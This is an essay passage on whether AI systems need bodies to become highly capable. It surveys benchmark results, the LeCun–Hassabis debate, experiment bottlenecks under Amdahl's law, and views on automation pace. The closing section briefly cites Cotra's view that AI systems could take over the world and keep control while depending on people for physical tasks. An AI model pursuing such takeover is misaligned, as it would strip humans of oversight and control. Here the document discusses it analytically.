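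Mathematics suits a system without a body unusually well, because a proof needs no measurements and a computer can check it. AI research is a somewhat harder test because it involves running experiments. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts when choosing what to try next. Models were less good at judging ideas. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose between pairs of safety research proposals, and the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

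The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It gives agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports 41.3% for that model.

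Some of this work is spatial, since an architect's plans have to fit together, so the rise counts against the idea that a system without a body is stuck at a low level. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored only about 21% on the same index. If Fable 5.2 can double that without a body, then a good part of the earlier models' failures must have had a cause other than lacking one. The remaining failures are harder to interpret. The agents didn't fail for lack of hands, since a person can do all these projects at a desk, but a critic could still suspect that they lacked the feel for space that people get from moving around.

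This evidence shows that a system can become highly capable without a body of its own. It doesn't show what text alone can do, because the leading models have also trained on images. People with bodies wrote the training data, so the evidence also leaves open whether intelligence could develop with no bodies anywhere in its history. That question has little bearing on models trained on human writing.

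### Cars, robots and cats

In July 2026 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson said that AI already beats most people at problems they can solve on paper. LeCun answered with cars, domestic robots and cats, which all involve moving through the world. Both can be right, since they were talking about different abilities, and the exchange was mainly about which abilities should count as intelligence.

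LeCun also used the cat comparison in an earlier dispute about whether general intelligence exists, when he cited Moravec's pattern and said that robots still can't do what any cat can. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that it was amazing that people had invented chess, and everything "from science to 747s", with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering (The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*).

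The cat is an awkward example for LeCun, who doesn't count skill from earlier training as intelligence. Much of a cat's agility comes from millions of years of evolution, which is arguably a kind of earlier training. Hassabis's reply shows that a brain shaped by physical life can go on to do abstract work, but not whether abstract work requires physical life first.

LeCun is right that a large share of human work is physical and that robots are still bad at it, partly because of their hardware. But in Andon Labs' test with a robot vacuum cleaner, language models did far worse than people even though other software controlled the wheels. The models had a body but couldn't use it well. If the definition of AGI includes physical work, the models fall short of it as well as the hardware.

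### Is a body the quickest route?

Even if a body isn't strictly necessary, robots could still be the fastest way to AGI. Ma and Narayanan expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because the physical world is already rich and consistent, and it would be very hard to build a digital environment to match it.

So far, AI has developed abstract reasoning before physical skill. Language models were proving theorems while robots still had trouble handling cups. This is probably mainly because developers didn't have to build a rich environment for language models from scratch. People had already put trillions of words online, and a computer can read them far faster than a robot can practise. Code and mathematics can also be checked automatically, which provides the feedback that Ma and Narayanan say an agent needs.

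Ma and Narayanan think a system could in theory learn even physical skill from images and sound, as some have learned a little about gravity. But they concede that this is extremely inefficient and that having a body may be the only practical way. V-JEPA 2's results suggest that a short period of practice is enough after training on video. If so, a system wouldn't need a body until near the end of its training.

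### Could a system without a body become superintelligent?

A system that outperformed everyone at mathematics, law, programming and all other mental work would be superintelligent by Morris and colleagues' definition, even if it couldn't pick up a cup. A stricter definition would also require it to surpass people at physical tasks. It would need robots for that, but it could help design them, and it might gain the necessary skill in several ways.

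A system that is good at research could write better simulators and practise in them millions of times. But a simulator contains only what somebody has measured or worked out. If nobody knows how a new kind of cable bends, the system can't find out by running the simulation again.

An AI without a body would need instruments to run experiments. In 2023 Daniil Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and their system planned and ran chemical reactions without a person making any of the decisions, although someone had to carry the sample plates between machines.

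An AI system without a body could have people do physical work for it. It could guide an electrician through a repair or hire a company to build a factory. This is the easiest way for it to act in the physical world, because people already have the physical skill that AI lacks. But they work at human speed, each has only one pair of hands, and they can refuse.

All of these routes involve waiting, and a formula known as Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. Suppose thinking takes up a share *p* of the time a project needs, and AI does the thinking *s* times faster. Then

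overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If thinking takes up half of a research project's time and AI does it 1,000 times faster, the project goes only about twice as fast, because the experiments take as long as before. An AI that thinks better might also need fewer experiments. If it needed 2.3 times fewer, the figure from *TasteVal*, the project would go about 4.6 times as fast. That figure comes from experiments run on computers and may not hold for chemistry or medicine. Some waits can't be shortened at all, such as the five years it takes to measure how many patients in a trial survive that long.

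Institutions cause further delay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (not Ma's co-author) (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Building a better robot hand is an open-ended task that also depends on people and organisations, because somebody has to test the hand on real objects, approve it for use near people, and persuade a factory to install it.

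Cotra expects less delay, at least within the AI industry. Cotra thinks regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would hold up adoption there by no more than a couple of years once the capabilities existed, because the industry is lightly regulated and keen to automate. Cotra also proposes replacing AGI with a more concrete milestone, a "self-sufficient AI population" that could keep running and copying itself if every human died. It would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and put up buildings. Cotra thinks this might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

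These views conflict less than they seem to, because a chip company can change its methods much faster than a hospital can. But Cotra's argument starts when AI can already do the physical work, and the robot results give little idea of how soon that will be. Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks. If so, the lack of a body wouldn't make a superintelligent system safe.
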